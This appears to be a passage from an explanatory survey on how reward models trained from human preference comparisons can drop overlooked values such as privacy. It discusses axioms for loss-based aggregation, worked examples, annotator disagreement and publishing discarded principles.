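In their model, each response is a point in a space of features, and each principle favours responses further along some direction. Ge, Halpern and colleagues had already proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a linear reward (a weighted sum of the features) can break both requirements when it is fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a broad class of similar losses.

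One of Hollender and Kraiczy's examples, with numbers filled in, shows how this happens. The features are clarity and discretion. A single principle scores each response by half its clarity plus its discretion, so it ranks A first, C second and B last. The reward model must learn its own two weights, with squares that add up to 1.

| Response | Clarity | Discretion | Principle's score | Learned reward |
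|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | About −0.01 |

Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in clarity, so the training loss is lowest when nearly all the weight goes to clarity. The reward model then ranks B above C, although the only principle favours C. In practice, the weights are limited even if nobody imposes a limit, because disagreement between principles also penalises large weights. The model therefore mostly learns common or large differences, at the expense of rare or subtle ones.

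A more flexible reward model does not guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more, with suitable limits on their parameters. They expect the same of deeper networks but have not proved it. The proofs use specially constructed data, so they show that failures can occur but not how often.

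Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons so that the differences between paired responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. A linear reward then satisfies Pareto optimality. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before training, but equalising the directions may require reweighting the pairs or collecting new ones. The conference version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (ICLR 2026) made a broader claim in its abstract, that uniform data would restore the guarantees. The November 2026 revision shows that uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary, and that majority consistency fails even with equal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable, because with two principles it would give the entire decision to whichever had 51% of the votes.

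Pareto optimality gives an overlooked value only modest protection. It applies when all the principles agree, but they disagree about a draft that leaks information and sounds warmer than the alternative. If the voters are annotators instead of principles, and they all miss the leak and prefer the warmer draft, the axiom requires the reward model to score that draft higher.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the comparisons unchanged and add a small correction to the reward of each response, just large enough to satisfy both requirements wherever the majority votes don't contradict one another. New responses have no such correction, so a second version of the method also penalises the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the linear part broke the requirements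 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which is still far from a guarantee for new responses.

### Keeping annotators' disagreement

When one annotator notices a leak and two do not, a majority vote discards the only informed judgment. In the example where annotators notice 30% of leaks and otherwise pick the leaking draft 80% of the time, exactly one of three annotators chooses the discreet draft in 41% of the privacy pairs. Keeping all the votes requires only extra storage and lets the developer return to those pairs.

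The choice of model determines what happens next to the dissenting vote. Xu and Jurgens sort more than 110 works into three families. The first assumes that each item has a single true label and estimates how reliable each annotator is. The second trains a separate predictor for each annotator. The third represents annotators as points in a shared space so it can learn from people who labelled only a few items. The first approach could make matters worse, because an annotator who notices leaks that everyone else misses will look unreliable. The other two preserve that annotator's view, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

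*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes a method that aims to represent groups of evaluators in proportion to their size. This would help if the same 30% of annotators noticed every privacy leak, but not if each annotator noticed a different 30% of the leaks, because then no group would consistently favour privacy.

Keeping each annotator's votes does not guarantee a better model. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each annotator of hateful posts, accuracy on disputed posts that the majority had labelled offensive fell from 45% to 25%. But the model was less confident in its mistakes on the boundary between hateful and offensive, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels, so it would be easier to use for flagging disputed posts for human review. They conclude that the annotation has to change, for example by using a graded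 scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts attack. The researchers acknowledge that recruiting these annotators exposes them to abuse aimed at them, and call for fair pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

### Publishing the discarded principles

A developer can publish every principle that calibration removed, along with its coverage, its agreement with the labels, the pair counts behind both figures and the rule that removed it. The entry for privacy might read "covers 100 of 10,000 pairs, matches 65, removed by the 10% floor", which would show readers that the labels had supported the principle. Hitzig and colleagues released their full set of criteria, which shows that this can work.

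Published counts also let developers combine evidence. Suppose five developers each have 20 pairs that differ on privacy, and the principle matches 13 of the 20 labels in each dataset. Each developer's margin of error runs from 43% to 82%, so none of them can rule out chance alone. Together they have 65 matches in 100 pairs, with a margin from 55% to 74%. They would need to use the same wording for the principle and a similar judge.

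Publishing the lists of principles takes little effort but doesn't by itself restore the values annotators overlooked. The lists can contain hundreds of principles, as in *PReMISE*, so readers need them sorted, perhaps with the principles about serious harms first. Example pairs would help readers judge whether annotators missed something, but the developer would first have to remove real people's private details.

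A list of discarded principles also can't include values that nobody proposed. To find those values, researchers have to ask people for their reasons and general principles, as Bell and colleagues did, before any of the remedies in the table can apply.

| Remedy | No pair raised it | Not noticed | Outweighed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on covered pairs, without a floor | Helps only if at least some pairs raised it | Helps if agreement stays above 50% | Drops the principle if it usually loses | Drops the principle |
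| Authors' starting weight | Keeps the full weight | Keeps most of the weight if the value is rare | Keeps too much weight if the value is rare | Keeps too much weight if the value is rare |
| Fixed limit | Keeps the principle | Keeps the principle | Overrules the annotators | Overrules the annotators |
| Relabelling by experts or with a critic | Needs new pairs | Corrects the labels | Experts may overrule the annotators | Experts may overrule the annotators |
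| Asking annotators again | Needs new pairs | Measures and corrects the loss | Confirms the annotators' ranking | Confirms the rejection |
| Balanced comparisons, with principles as voters | Needs new pairs | Protects the value where all principles agree | No protection where principles conflict | Protects the value where all principles agree |
| Keeping every vote | No help | Helps if some annotators noticed | Preserves minority views | Preserves minority views |
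| Publishing discarded principles | Reveals the lack of pairs | Lets others investigate | Lets others dispute the ranking | Lets others dispute the rejection |
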